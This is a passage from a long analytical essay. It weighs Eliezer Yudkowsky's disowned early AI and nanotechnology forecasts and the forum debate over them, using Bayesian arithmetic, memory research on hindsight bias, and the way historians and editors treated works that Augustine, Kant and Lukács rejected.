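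Yudkowsky credits his younger self with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". He thinks this was better than hiding behind a very wide range centred on the same date, "produced by the same basically bad thought processes". Habryka correctly read the passage as a straightforward admission of error, so Garfinkel was mistaken to suggest that Yudkowsky had never publicly acknowledged his failed forecasts.

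But Yudkowsky does not say what the bad thought processes were, or whether his false alarm about nanotechnology should affect how people judge his warnings about AI. He says a fuller treatment became too much of a digression and he might post it separately.

Near the start of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky comes closer to what Garfinkel wanted, though he is criticising somebody else. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2010 by estimating the brain's computing power and extending a graph of computer speeds. Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast researchers learn about intelligence, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. A graph can show the first, but nobody knows the other two, so nobody can calculate the date.

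This criticism also applies to his own message of January 2001. In it he argued that the brain needs so many cells working at once because each is so slow, and that a computer running at 200 steps a second would need enormous parallel power just to run a spreadsheet. He concluded that AI needed far less computing power than he had thought, and gave this as one reason for expecting it sooner. In 2021 he made the same argument, again with a spreadsheet, but concluded only that an AI could in principle need less computing power than a brain, and did not use it to predict a date.

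That is a real change of method, though readers have to compare the two texts to see it, because Yudkowsky presents the error as Moravec's. The change applies only to dates. In the same dialogue he states his claim about computing power without a "very probably" and regards it as something a clear thinker should simply accept. Garfinkel was worried about Yudkowsky's confidence in catastrophe as well as his timing, and changing how he handles dates does not settle the concern about catastrophe.

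### How much a disavowal should change the odds

An example with invented numbers helps show what Habryka and his opponents disagreed about. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that an author is overconfident today, then learns that one of the author's old forecasts failed and what the author later did about it. For each piece of evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that evidence if the author is overconfident divided by its chance if the author is not.

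| What the reader learns | Assumed chance if overconfident | Assumed chance if not | Likelihood ratio | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author made a dramatic forecast that failed | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 to 1 |
| The author then disowned everything from that period | 50% | 60% | 5/6 | 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 to 1 |
| The author instead named the faulty method and changed it | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 to 1 |

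The failed forecast raises the probability that the author is overconfident from 50% to 75%. A blanket disavowal lowers it only to about 71%, because an overconfident author is almost as likely to issue one as a careful author. Naming the faulty method and changing it brings the probability back to 50%, because an author who has not improved is much less likely to do that than one who has.

On these assumptions, both sides were partly right. A disavowal does not erase the forecast, because its ratio of 3 remains in the calculation in the last two rows. But Habryka was right that the author's later conduct is also evidence, and it can outweigh the failed forecast. The notice on Yudkowsky's website belongs in the middle row. His 2021 argument about dates moves him towards the bottom row, but only for that kind of forecast.

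One commenter doubted that the nanotechnology forecast could count, because if it had come true nobody would be alive to say so. Another replied with the example of a friend who thinks a bomb in the room has an even chance of exploding every minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, the friend is probably wrong. The first commenter conceded this, but still felt uneasy about penalising Yudkowsky for a forecast he could never have collected a bet on. The puzzle hardly matters in this case, because he expected the technology by 2010 and it did not arrive.

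### Picking the bad ones

The ratio of 3 applies only if the reader came across the forecast by chance. Garfinkel had looked for bad ones, and called his examples "cherry-picked". He wrote that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better, but thought a biased sample was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his successes. Habryka answered that he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. Someone replied that writing one would be a good idea if he did it politely.

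The way a critic searches can remove most of the evidence. Suppose an author made twenty independent forecasts, each with the chances of failure in the table, and a critic reports one that failed. An overconfident author would have at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. A careful author would have one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 87.8%. The likelihood ratio is then

0.999 ÷ 0.878 = 1.14

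and the odds barely change. If the critic had only two forecasts to choose from, the ratio would be 0.51 ÷ 0.19, or about 2.7.

Garfinkel's search fell between these cases. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and had come to think that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's work. There can't have been many such beliefs, so if one proved wrong, that would be strong evidence. But he had written down the first examples that came to mind, then realised he could not show that they were the main ones.

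Habryka noticed that both clear examples came from the same early period, so they provide little evidence about the later stages. They also aren't independent, because Yudkowsky wanted AI early partly so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each example would count much of the same mistake twice.

### Original or well calibrated

The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought Garfinkel was wrong to focus on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance come true. Ngo thought originality was rarer and more valuable. He argued that most people with a cleaner record than Yudkowsky had never made any big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought the main purpose of deferring to someone was to decide which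 ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky deserved more weight in that decision than almost anyone.

Garfinkel replied that a person can be unusually inventive without giving reliable probabilities. He thought his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of catastrophe was closer to 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave the example of someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone. That person should divide the value of preventing other causes of extinction by 10,000, since that work matters only in the one case in 10,000 where people survive AI. Someone who puts the risk below 50% should divide that value by less than two.

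Ngo answered that people should correct for the overconfidence and then defer to what remains. He supposed that the value of an organisation built around Yudkowsky's ideas depended on whether a few key claims were true. Yudkowsky might give them 90% and Ngo 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight yields

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

so the organisation looks about twice as valuable as it would to someone who relied on Ngo alone. Shah thought this was a poor way to compare charities, because it implied that no project could be worth much more than another that a critic preferred. He also noted that even if people merely divided their resources among advisers, cutting one adviser's share from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of the total.

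Ngo eventually proposed judging people by how well their recommended policies would have worked. He thought Yudkowsky did well by this test because he had persuaded people to start research on AI safety early. But in 2000 Yudkowsky was writing that people should build superhuman AI as fast as possible, and he later said the result would have been a catastrophe. The disowned texts therefore do worse on Ngo's test than on Garfinkel's, which counts only their wrong dates against them.

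Old texts also affect who gets credit for originality. The writer Gwern Branwen gave Yudkowsky most of the credit for the field and described Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as essentially Yudkowsky's work with an Oxford logo. Another commenter had found a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky wanted to let a superintelligence choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. By Yudkowsky's own account, he fully grasped this only in 2002. Someone else pointed out that Bostrom's book borrowed terms from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, so the influence went both ways.

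### What Garfinkel would change

Garfinkel had warned in the post that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something. After the discussion, he listed four changes he would make. He would either defend his overall claim about deference properly or drop it, because he had not weighed Yudkowsky's failures against Yudkowsky's long experience and role in founding the field. He would explain how he had found his examples. He would say more clearly that his objection to the sudden-jump scenario was about how much confidence in it was reasonable at the time. He would also qualify or remove an example about theorems on rational choice, because Shah and Habryka had shown him a more charitable reading of Yudkowsky's argument.

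He did not withdraw either of the dated forecasts. He still thought that they suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers. He also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, since overconfidence can lead someone to accept an idea early.

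His second thoughts leave the narrower, more defensible claim that the old forecasts are some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability but don't establish how much weight his estimates deserve.

### The 2020 forecast, revisited in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 forum argument, Yudkowsky used an old forecast against other people in much the same way. His main target was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which he had attacked in the 2021 dialogue. According to *Biological Anchors*, a February 2022 essay about the dispute, Cotra had given a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Yudkowsky called a median of 2050 crazy in retrospect and blamed it on a desire to sound moderate.

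A critic thought it unfair to mock other people's forecasts without having published a clear one. A defender found one in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where Yudkowsky had admitted to behaving like someone "whose median seems to fall well before 2050". The defender took this to mean a median of about 2040 for the arrival of AGI. Another reader replied that Cotra's report had given about a 25% chance by 2040, so Yudkowsky's 50% was hardly a different forecast. The reader later withdrew this comment, saying it was written in annoyance, but the arithmetic is fair. If AGI arrives by 2040, Yudkowsky will have given that outcome about twice the probability that Cotra did.

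*Biological Anchors* gives him more credit. It mentions that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Even odds are about five times the 10% that Cotra gave for 2031. How far ahead he was depends on whether a half-joking bet counts as a forecast.

In 2025, Yudkowsky's supporters said he was arguing that the errors in Cotra's report exposed a faulty method of thinking, not merely that the report was wrong. Garfinkel had drawn the same kind of inference from the texts of 1999 and 2001. One participant objected that calling an error obvious afterwards adds nothing to having predicted it, because many errors look obvious in hindsight. Another corrected Yudkowsky's claim that a second report, by Joe Carlsmith, gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI that pursues goals. The 80% was for there being strong incentives to build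 a much more narrowly defined kind of system.

People were still arguing about both sets of forecasts in 2026. In January, a forum commenter linked to Garfinkel's post in a discussion of an OpenAI model. In a later exchange about Cotra's report, apparently from February, another commenter warned that the social-pressure explanation was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

Online lists of predictions can make Yudkowsky's record look better or worse than it is. Longterm Wiki marks him correct for a 2021 bet about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. But it lists his probability as more than 16%, so he may still have thought AI would probably fail. He deserves credit only relative to people who thought a win was less likely.

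Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous catalogue, lists his 1999 nanotechnology forecast as a failure and notes that he has acknowledged it was badly miscalibrated. It quotes him as giving a "greater than 70% chance" of nanotechnology between 2003 and 2015, which matches neither of the wordings discussed in 2022. If the quotation is genuine, he put a probability on a range of years in 1999, although in his 2021 dialogue he excuses himself for not having done so.

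## What memory research says about people's accounts of their former beliefs

An author can misreport an old opinion in good faith. If Yudkowsky did put a probability on nanotechnology in 1999, he may have forgotten it by 2021. Psychologists test such memories by recording what people think, waiting, and then asking them what they used to think. Some of these studies find that people remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, while others find that people exaggerate how much they have changed. An author describing a change of mind could make both errors in the same essay.

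### Students who did not notice that they had changed

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a 1973 study in which the psychologists Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues. One was busing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, the experimenters invited students to discuss busing in groups of three who all agreed with one another. They added a fourth student to each group who secretly worked for them and had a stock of arguments for the other side. Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it now opposed it.

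The experimenters then asked the students what they had originally thought, and warned that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. A control group remembered accurately, but the students who had been through the discussion recalled opinions close to their new ones. On average, the former supporters remembered opposing busing, and more strongly than the former opponents remembered opposing it. None of them said the discussion had changed their position.

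Bem and McConnell had found much the same in 1970 with students who changed their views after writing essays against them. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinions.

An author who changed in this way would not write a conversion story, because they would not know their views had changed. If they did notice, they would probably understate the change and say they had half believed the new view all along.

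The political scientist Gregory Markus studied how political attitudes changed over nine years without an experimenter's intervention. He used a long-running American survey, described in *Struggles for Equality* (2011), that began in 1965 with 1,669 final-year students at 97 high schools, along with one or both of each student's parents. The researchers interviewed the students again in 1973 and 1982. In a 1986 paper, Markus compared the attitudes that people in 1982 remembered holding in 1973 with the answers they had given in 1973. On most issues, their memories were closer to their 1982 attitudes than to their 1973 answers.

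Interest in a subject does not seem to protect people from such errors. Niemi, Katz and Newman used similar surveys to check whether Americans could remember which party they had identified with, and found very large errors even among people highly interested in politics.

Some people may have made these errors because they never held a real opinion, rather than because their memory failed. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite earlier research in which people's answers to some survey questions varied almost at random over time. Someone who picked an answer in 1973 to satisfy an interviewer had no opinion to remember in 1982. Someone who spent years writing about a belief and defending it is much less likely to have lacked a real opinion, so the survey results probably exaggerate how badly an author would remember a former belief.

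### Remembering a forecast once the result is in

The best data on remembered confidence come from an Israeli study, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the researchers asked university students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes for each visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. Some time after the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

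Among the 116 students in the combined groups, about three-quarters mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, although the difference could be due to chance in groups this small. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly erred in the expected direction, by remembering probabilities that were too low, and that share is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

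Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical remembered probability for each original one, in percentage points:

remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original (for events the students thought had happened)

remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original (for events they thought had not)

A student who gave an event a 20% chance would typically remember saying about 61% if it happened, and one who gave an event an 80% chance would remember about 57% if it did not. The second effect hardly shows in the head count because most of the events that did not happen had seemed unlikely from the start, so the remembered figure could not fall much.

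If these results apply to people who made failed AI forecasts, someone who was 80% sure of superhuman AI by 2010 might later recall thinking it only slightly more likely than not, and would see less need to ask what had gone wrong. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who forget how surprised they were have less reason to change how they predict.

Later researchers have found the same pattern with material other than news. Blank and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff on general knowledge. People who learned, for instance, that the story of Aladdin came from Persia and not China remembered having been more confident of that answer than they had been. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight*, credits the Nixon study and another by Fischhoff with launching research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one had known what would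 happen.

Yudkowsky knew this research. He cited the Nixon study in his post *Hindsight bias* and told readers, "You have to write down your predictions in advance." His critics now use the predictions he wrote down in the 1990s.

### Running down the past self

In *From chump to champ* (2001), Anne Wilson and Michael Ross studied how people judge their former selves, rather than how they remember particular opinions. They ran six studies to test the idea that people keep a good opinion of themselves by criticising who they were long ago and praising who they were recently. Participants rated their distant past selves below their present ones. In the third study, the researchers also had participants' self-ratings from the earlier time. Participants' current ratings were no higher than these, yet looking back, they believed they had improved.

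They also thought they had improved more than their acquaintances and siblings had over the same period. A belief that everyone matures doesn't explain this, because they would then have seen as much improvement in others as in themselves.

On this theory, an author will be hard on work from twenty years ago and much easier on work from last year. The author should be harshest about the qualities they value most, which for someone who writes about rationality would include good reasoning. The harshness also depends on how distant the past feels, which is only loosely related to how many years have passed. Yudkowsky's homepage distances him from his early writings about as much as possible by attributing them to "a different person".

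The evidence here is weaker than the evidence on remembered opinions. In *Change Over Time*, a student paper from Gustavus Adolphus College, participants rated themselves and other people as they currently were and as they had been three and a half months earlier. They gave the same ratings for both dates, even when the researcher made the earlier date feel distant. One student project covering such a short period cannot overturn six studies, but it suggests that the effect is not automatic.

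*A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach, 2024) presents a more recent theory that doesn't rely on vanity. It assumes that good human qualities are more common than bad ones, and that bad ones are more varied. The qualities a person shares with their younger self are therefore likely to be good, such as friendliness, while the differences are likely to be faults. The theory predicts that people will think well of the similarities and less well of the differences. An essay about how its author changed describes the differences, so it will tend to make the younger self look bad even if the author has no wish to look better now.

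A feeling of having improved is poor evidence of improvement, but it isn't evidence against improvement either. Some authors really were wrong at twenty, and they would judge their early writings as harshly as authors who only feel they have improved.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

*Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians remember their political and economic past, takes up an explanation of Ross's that covers both errors. People cannot simply look up an old attitude, so they work it out, using whatever theory they have about how stable such things are. In effect they calculate

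remembered belief = present belief − assumed change

Suppose an author's fear of AI was 4 out of 10 in 2000 and is 9 today. If the author believes their views change little, they might assume a change of 2, remember a 7, and write that they had always been uneasy. If they see themselves as a convert, they might assume a change of 8, remember a 1, and write that they had seen no danger at all.

The students in the busing study assumed their opinions had barely changed when they had changed a lot, while Wilson and Ross's participants assumed they had improved when they hadn't. The two groups were also thinking about different things. People have no particular reason to expect their opinion on school policy to change, but most expect to become wiser or more capable with age.

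This explanation can account for either result after the fact, which is a weakness. Ross accepted that people do not always apply these theories, but he did not explore when they do. An author's published story gives a clue, though, because it shows which theory the author holds. Someone who writes about a conversion believes that they changed a great deal on that subject, so they will probably exaggerate the change, as Yudkowsky did in 2008 when he remembered seeing no "hint of danger" in work that he had once accepted might kill everyone. On subjects the story leaves out, the author has no theory of change and will probably assume that they always thought as they do now. The omission of a belief from a conversion story is therefore weak evidence that the belief stayed the same.

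### Students and authors

Most people in these studies were students or survey respondents recalling an answer they had marked on a questionnaire and never expected to see again. An author has usually thought about the belief for years and argued for it in public, which should make it easier to remember. More importantly, an author can reread the text.

Writing an opinion down does not, by itself, help people remember it much more accurately. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions before the visits what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned towards the known results about as often as those of the students who had written predictions down. Knowing that somebody could check is not enough either. Goethals and Reckman's students misremembered their original answers even though they knew the experimenters had them. Rereading the original protects against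 these errors, but authors who are embarrassed by their early work have a good reason not to reread it.

Unlike the students, authors tell their story more than once, which can distort their memory. In four experiments reported in Tversky and Marsh's *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, participants read a story, wrote a slanted letter about one of its characters, and later tried to remember the original. The slant affected what they remembered and, in most of the experiments, the kind of mistakes they made. An author who has explained a change of mind in interviews, essays and replies to critics may end up remembering the explanation rather than the change itself. When several accounts survive, the earliest is usually the best to use, even if a later one is fuller.

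### What rereading cannot correct

An old text can show an author what they claimed, but not why they believed it. People are often bad at identifying their own reasons even minutes later. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which subjects took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. The experimenters had first given some of them a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations and trembling. These subjects tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only 3 of the 12 the experimenters interviewed said they had thought of this. One typical answer was that the subject had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

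In another experiment, from 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. When asked how they had thought of it, they said it had just dawned on them. One participant, a psychology professor, described a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. Even when pressed, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

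Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and are right when the real cause happens to be obvious and plausible. An author who says that an argument changed their mind may therefore be right, since an argument is an obvious and plausible cause. The finding also gives readers reason to look more carefully for causes that a good story would leave out, such as a friend's approval, a new job or boredom with the old project. Some of Nisbett and Wilson's own evidence has the weakness they describe, because it consists of other psychologists recalling what their subjects used to say.

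Authors' memories of how confident they were are nearly as open to error, because few of the early texts on AI contain probabilities they could check. Fischhoff and Beyth sorted the events by whether each student believed they had happened, whether or not they actually had, and the Aladdin experiment suggests that the same distortion occurs with facts as well as events. An author who is now convinced that superhuman AI is dangerous may therefore err in their own favour and remember their early doubts as stronger than they were, even though nobody has yet shown that the danger is real.

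People also remember dates poorly, because they seldom store them. Brown, Rips and Shevell (1982), in *Temporal Judgments About Natural Events*, note that people can give the exact date of a few momentous events, such as the assassination of John F. Kennedy, but are rarely that precise about others. They have to estimate the other dates, and may do so roughly by how much they can recall, so a vivid episode may seem more recent than it was. A change of mind is even harder to date, since it may have taken months and left no public trace. An author who says it happened "before the book came out" gives readers something to check and deserves more trust than one who gives only a year.

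## How historians and editors treat works their authors rejected

Historians and textual editors dealt with disowned works long before anyone wrote about superhuman AI. Augustine, Immanuel Kant and Georg Lukács each told readers how to treat the writings he no longer agreed with. Scholars followed some of these instructions and rejected others, for reasons that also apply to the early texts on AI.

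### Augustine's corrections

Augustine, the Christian bishop and theologian, was seventy-two when he began the *Retractationes* in 427. The title is closer in meaning to "reconsiderations" than to "retractions". He reviewed nearly all his writings and, according to the publisher of a modern translation, *Revisions*, summarised them, corrected them and sometimes expressed regret. He took them in the order he had written them, and suggested in the prologue that people who read them in that order might see how he had improved as he wrote.

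Augustine's corrections are specific. He recalls that in an early commentary he took Paul's words "the Law is spiritual; but I am carnal" to describe a person living under religious law without God's grace, and not Paul himself. After reading commentators whose authority impressed him, he saw that the words could also describe Paul.

Augustine also defended work he still liked. In his entry on the *Confessions*, published separately as *Augustine's Testimony Concerning the Confessions*, he wrote that the book still moved him as it had when he was writing it, and that what other people thought of it was "their own affair".

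Scholars use the *Retractationes*, Augustine's review of his own writings, to date his works. One English edition of an early treatise puts his later remarks in notes at the passages they concern, so readers can compare the original with the correction and accept either one. Yudkowsky's website gives a single cut-off date, which is much less helpful to readers. But Augustine was also influencing how people would read him after his death, so his review is better evidence of what he thought at seventy-two than of what he had thought at forty.

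### Kant's cut-off date

In a letter of 13 October 1797, Kant asked the editor of his shorter works, Johann Heinrich Tieftrunk, to leave out everything from before 1770. Kant had begun to move towards the "critical" philosophy that made him famous in that year, when he was forty-six, so the request covered more than student essays. Publishers had been issuing unauthorised collections of his shorter works since 1793, and Kant had twice announced that he would bring out a corrected edition himself before he left the job to Tieftrunk, a professor at Halle. Tieftrunk's collection was the first that Kant authorised, according to Kant in the Classroom's *Kant's Writings*.

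Tieftrunk's 1799 collection, *Imanuel Kant's vermischte Schriften*, included early works that Kant had rejected. The library record shows that it was presented as a "genuine and complete edition".

A century later the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey went much further and persuaded the Prussian Academy of Sciences to publish everything of Kant's that survived, including letters, manuscripts and students' lecture notes. In the preface, he explained that Kant had valued his earlier works only as far as they agreed with his later system (Königlich Preußische Akademie der Wissenschaften, *Vorwort*). Dilthey wanted to use them to show how that system had developed. He also thought that great thinkers explore possibilities in their youth that their mature systems leave out, and that some of these matter to philosophy later. The Academy's first volume therefore contains the early writings (Kant in the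 Classroom, *Academy Edition*).

Kant's editors overruled him about what to print, but they arranged the texts according to his decisions, so readers can see what he decided about each one. They counted a text among his "works" only if he had published it himself or had expressly told somebody else to. For example, Dilthey thought Kant's unpublished introduction to the *Critique of Judgment* was nearly equal in standing to the published works, but he put it with the manuscripts because Kant had not made a final decision to publish it.

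Later scholars have used the early works to question the break that Kant saw in 1770. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophical Development* reports that his career is usually divided at that date, but adds that recent studies find his development far more unified. Readers can judge the break for themselves because some editors ignored Kant's request to leave the early works out. One modern volume of Kant in English consists entirely of eleven theoretical works from the last fifteen years of the early period.

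### Lukács and the book he could not stop

Lukács, a Hungarian Marxist philosopher, published *History and Class Consciousness* in 1923. He argued that the working class would transform society once it fully understood its own position. In June 1924 Grigory Zinoviev, a leader of the Communist International, attacked him publicly. Baehrens, in *Preface to the New Edition (1967)*, shows that Lukács still recommended the book in articles of 1925 and 1926. Lukács also wrote a defence of the book but never published it. The defence first appeared in 1996, and then in English as *A Defence of History and Class Consciousness* (2000).

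Georg Lukács changed his mind about *History and Class Consciousness* in Moscow in 1930, when he read unpublished early manuscripts by Marx. In the book he had treated alienation and objectification as the same thing. Objectification is what people do whenever they turn thoughts into objects or words, and no society could exist without it. Alienation, he now believed, happens only where social conditions set the things people make against them. If the two were identical, a revolution could not end alienation without also doing away with objects.

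For decades Lukács refused to allow a reprint of *History and Class Consciousness*. In a 1933 typescript that he never published, he wrote that no one should expect the book to bring them closer to Marxism. But a publisher brought out a French translation without his permission in 1960, and several pirated German editions were already circulating. He then agreed to include the book in his collected works, with a critical preface dated March 1967 that he wanted in every later edition and translation.

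In *Preface to the New Edition, 1967*, Lukács set out the errors of *History and Class Consciousness* at length, though he still endorsed some passages, such as his definition of orthodox Marxism as a method rather than a set of conclusions. He felt a duty to warn readers because the most influential parts were "precisely those parts of the book that I regard as theoretically false". If readers had been responding to the true arguments, he wrote, his own reaction would have been "wholly uninteresting and irrelevant".

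The warning came too late to make much difference. When the English translation appeared, nearly fifty years after the original, Stedman Jones remarked in *The Marxism of the Early Lukács* that many of the book's themes had become familiar to much of the Western left. Readers can still find an argument convincing after its author has rejected it.

Lukács also admitted that one of his disavowals had been false. In 1929 he drafted the Blum Theses, a political programme for the Hungarian Communist Party. When he heard that a rival planned to expel him for it, he published a self-criticism, although he was "firmly convinced" that he was right. He called the self-criticism an "entry ticket" to the struggle against fascism. A few years later he publicly criticised *History and Class Consciousness* for similar tactical reasons and in the same official jargon, but he said that this criticism was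 sincere.

Readers in the 1930s would have had trouble telling which of Lukács's two self-criticisms was sincere. Lukács offered outside evidence that the first was not. In 1950 József Révai, the party's chief ideologist, had traced Lukács's literary views of the late 1940s back to the Blum Theses, so Lukács had evidently not given them up. His later philosophical work supports his claim that the second was sincere. He was still under political pressure in 1967, since the Hungarian party accepted his ten-year-old application for membership only that August, but he had little to gain by admitting that he had once lied to the party.

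He also checked his memory against his old articles, and acknowledged that he could not document part of the late 1920s. Yet the preface does not mention the unpublished defence of the book. A reader who relied on the preface would not know that he had prepared a detailed answer to his critics before he came to agree with some of them.

### What an author could have meant

In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the English historian Quentin Skinner tried to say what understanding an old text requires, and criticised two common approaches. Some historians studied the text alone, as if every great writer had answered the same timeless questions, while others explained it by the social conditions of its time. Skinner thought both missed what the author had meant by writing it. Times Higher Education's *How do we find out what he meant?* gives him most of the credit for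 ending the first approach in the history of political thought.

He was particularly worried about anachronism. A historian may notice a familiar phrase and credit a writer with a view on a subject the writer could not have meant to discuss. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, who distinguished between making laws and carrying them out in the fourteenth century. Historians had debated Marsilius's position on the separation of powers, a doctrine that took shape long after his death.

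In a later chapter, *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, Skinner used the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin to separate what a sentence means from what a speaker does by saying it. "We launch in 2010" could be a forecast, a promise or an appeal for volunteers. Only the forecast would be wrong simply because 2010 passed without a launch.

Skinner also held that historians may not say an author meant or did something if the author could never have accepted that description as correct. This gives authors special but not final authority over accounts of what they meant. An observer may explain a person's behaviour more fully than that person can, as long as the explanation does not depend on concepts the person lacked. Kant similarly wrote of understanding an author "better than he understood himself".

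Authors' authority over what their work meant probably doesn't last for decades. They have it because they know their own purposes and use their own concepts. Thirty years later they only remember those purposes, and concepts they have learned since can slip into their account of the old ones. In 2008 Yudkowsky judged his 1997 AI design using an idea of optimisation that, by his own account, he worked out only in 2002. His judgment may be right, but it can't describe what he meant in 1997. Hibbard recalls his 2001 column as mainly about politics, but most of it is about other things.

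Lukács distinguished his intentions from his book's place in Marxism when he wrote that it had joined a mistaken tendency "contrary to the subjective intentions of its author". He knew those intentions first-hand, but he judged the book's place in Marxism as any other critic would.

An older author is still a better witness than most to what an early work meant. They may remember whom they were answering, or that a remark was a joke, and Skinner warned that historians easily miss deliberate irony. But if the memory conflicts with the text, it is not necessarily right just because it is the author's.

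Against Skinner, *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation* denies that understanding requires studying an author's linguistic context, though it accepts such study as a useful habit. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, argues that Skinner's own position has flaws like those he attacked in others. For the early texts on AI, it is enough to treat the study of context as a useful habit. Anyone can follow most of Yudkowsky's sentences without research, but a reader who doesn't know how he used "Singularity" or "Friendly" in 2001 will misread some of them.

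### Which version to print

Editors face the same problem in practice, because they have to choose which words to print. For works written since the invention of printing, they at first based their editions on the last text the author had overseen, according to Literariness' *Textual Criticism* (2020). The American scholars Fredson Bowers and G. Thomas Tanselle later led a school that tried to recover what the author had intended. *Intentionalism*, a reference entry, notes that Tanselle recognised initial and intermediate intentions as well as final ones, but that editors usually pursue the final one. Pursuing the final intention makes sense for a novel that a printer has garbled or a poem that its author has polished.

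Following an author's last wish works badly when the wish is that nobody should read the text, because the editor would have nothing to print. In a 1976 essay, Tanselle addressed part of this problem by distinguishing revisions that improve a work as the author first conceived it from revisions that change its purpose. He thought editors should treat a work revised in the second way as a separate work. The size of a revision does not determine which kind it is. Adding "friendly" to *The Singularitarian Principles*, for example, would be a small edit that changed the movement's purpose.

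In the 1980s the American critic Jerome McGann rejected the author's final intention as the general goal of editing. He argued that authors produce books together with publishers, editors and others, and that a text's authority comes from that collaboration. On this view, MIRI's decision to reissue *Creating Friendly AI* without a warning is part of the book's history, whatever Yudkowsky intended.

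Others doubt that editors can know an author's intention. An editor quoted in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing objects that intentions change and that scholars can only guess at them from the written record, so appealing to intention replaces a textual problem with a psychological one. Gabler, in *Unsought Encounters*, traces the older method to work on Shakespeare, whose editors had to reconstruct a text from faulty printed copies. Editors of web pages more often have several accurate copies of different versions.

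The right version depends on what the reader wants to know. Yudkowsky's latest statement shows what he advises today, but a reader who wants to know what he advised in January 2000 needs a copy from that month, even if he has since improved the wording. Mixing versions causes errors that readers may not notice, such as the name "MIRI" in his 2008 account of the year 2000.

### Six questions to ask

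People often argue about disowned texts because they treat several questions as one, even though a text and its disavowal are good evidence for different things.

| Question | Better witness | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What did the text say? | The text, in a dated copy | Later summaries tend to soften or sharpen it |
| Did the author believe it? | Usually the text, read with the author's other writing and actions from the time | Later memories drift, but a later account may reveal that the author wrote under pressure |
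| Who else believed it? | Neither | Only other people's writings and actions can show this |
| When did the author stop believing it? | Dated texts from before and after the change | A disavowal shows only that the change had happened by then |
| Why did the author stop? | The disavowal, preferably an early one | It is often the only evidence, although people misjudge their own reasons |
| Was the claim true? | Neither | The answer depends on the world and on the arguments |

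The exceptions matter most when the question is what an author believed. Lukács's self-criticism of 1929 is a contemporaneous text, but he did not believe it, and if he had not later admitted this, historians would have had to infer it from his conduct. Dilthey pointed out that Kant's lectures were for beginners, so even a perfect transcript might not contain everything Kant had concluded. People writing for recruits, donors or opponents also choose what to say, without necessarily lying.

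Authors are especially unreliable about who agreed with them. Lukács blamed his book's errors largely on the tendencies of its time, which made the book seem representative. He may have been right, but other communists were criticising it within months of publication, so not everyone on his side shared its views.

An author's confession of error counts against a claim only if the author had good reasons for changing their mind. Readers can examine Lukács's distinction between alienation and objectification for themselves. But his self-criticism of the Blum Theses gave them no reason to reject the Theses, because he still thought they were right.

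### One sentence from *The Plan to Singularity*

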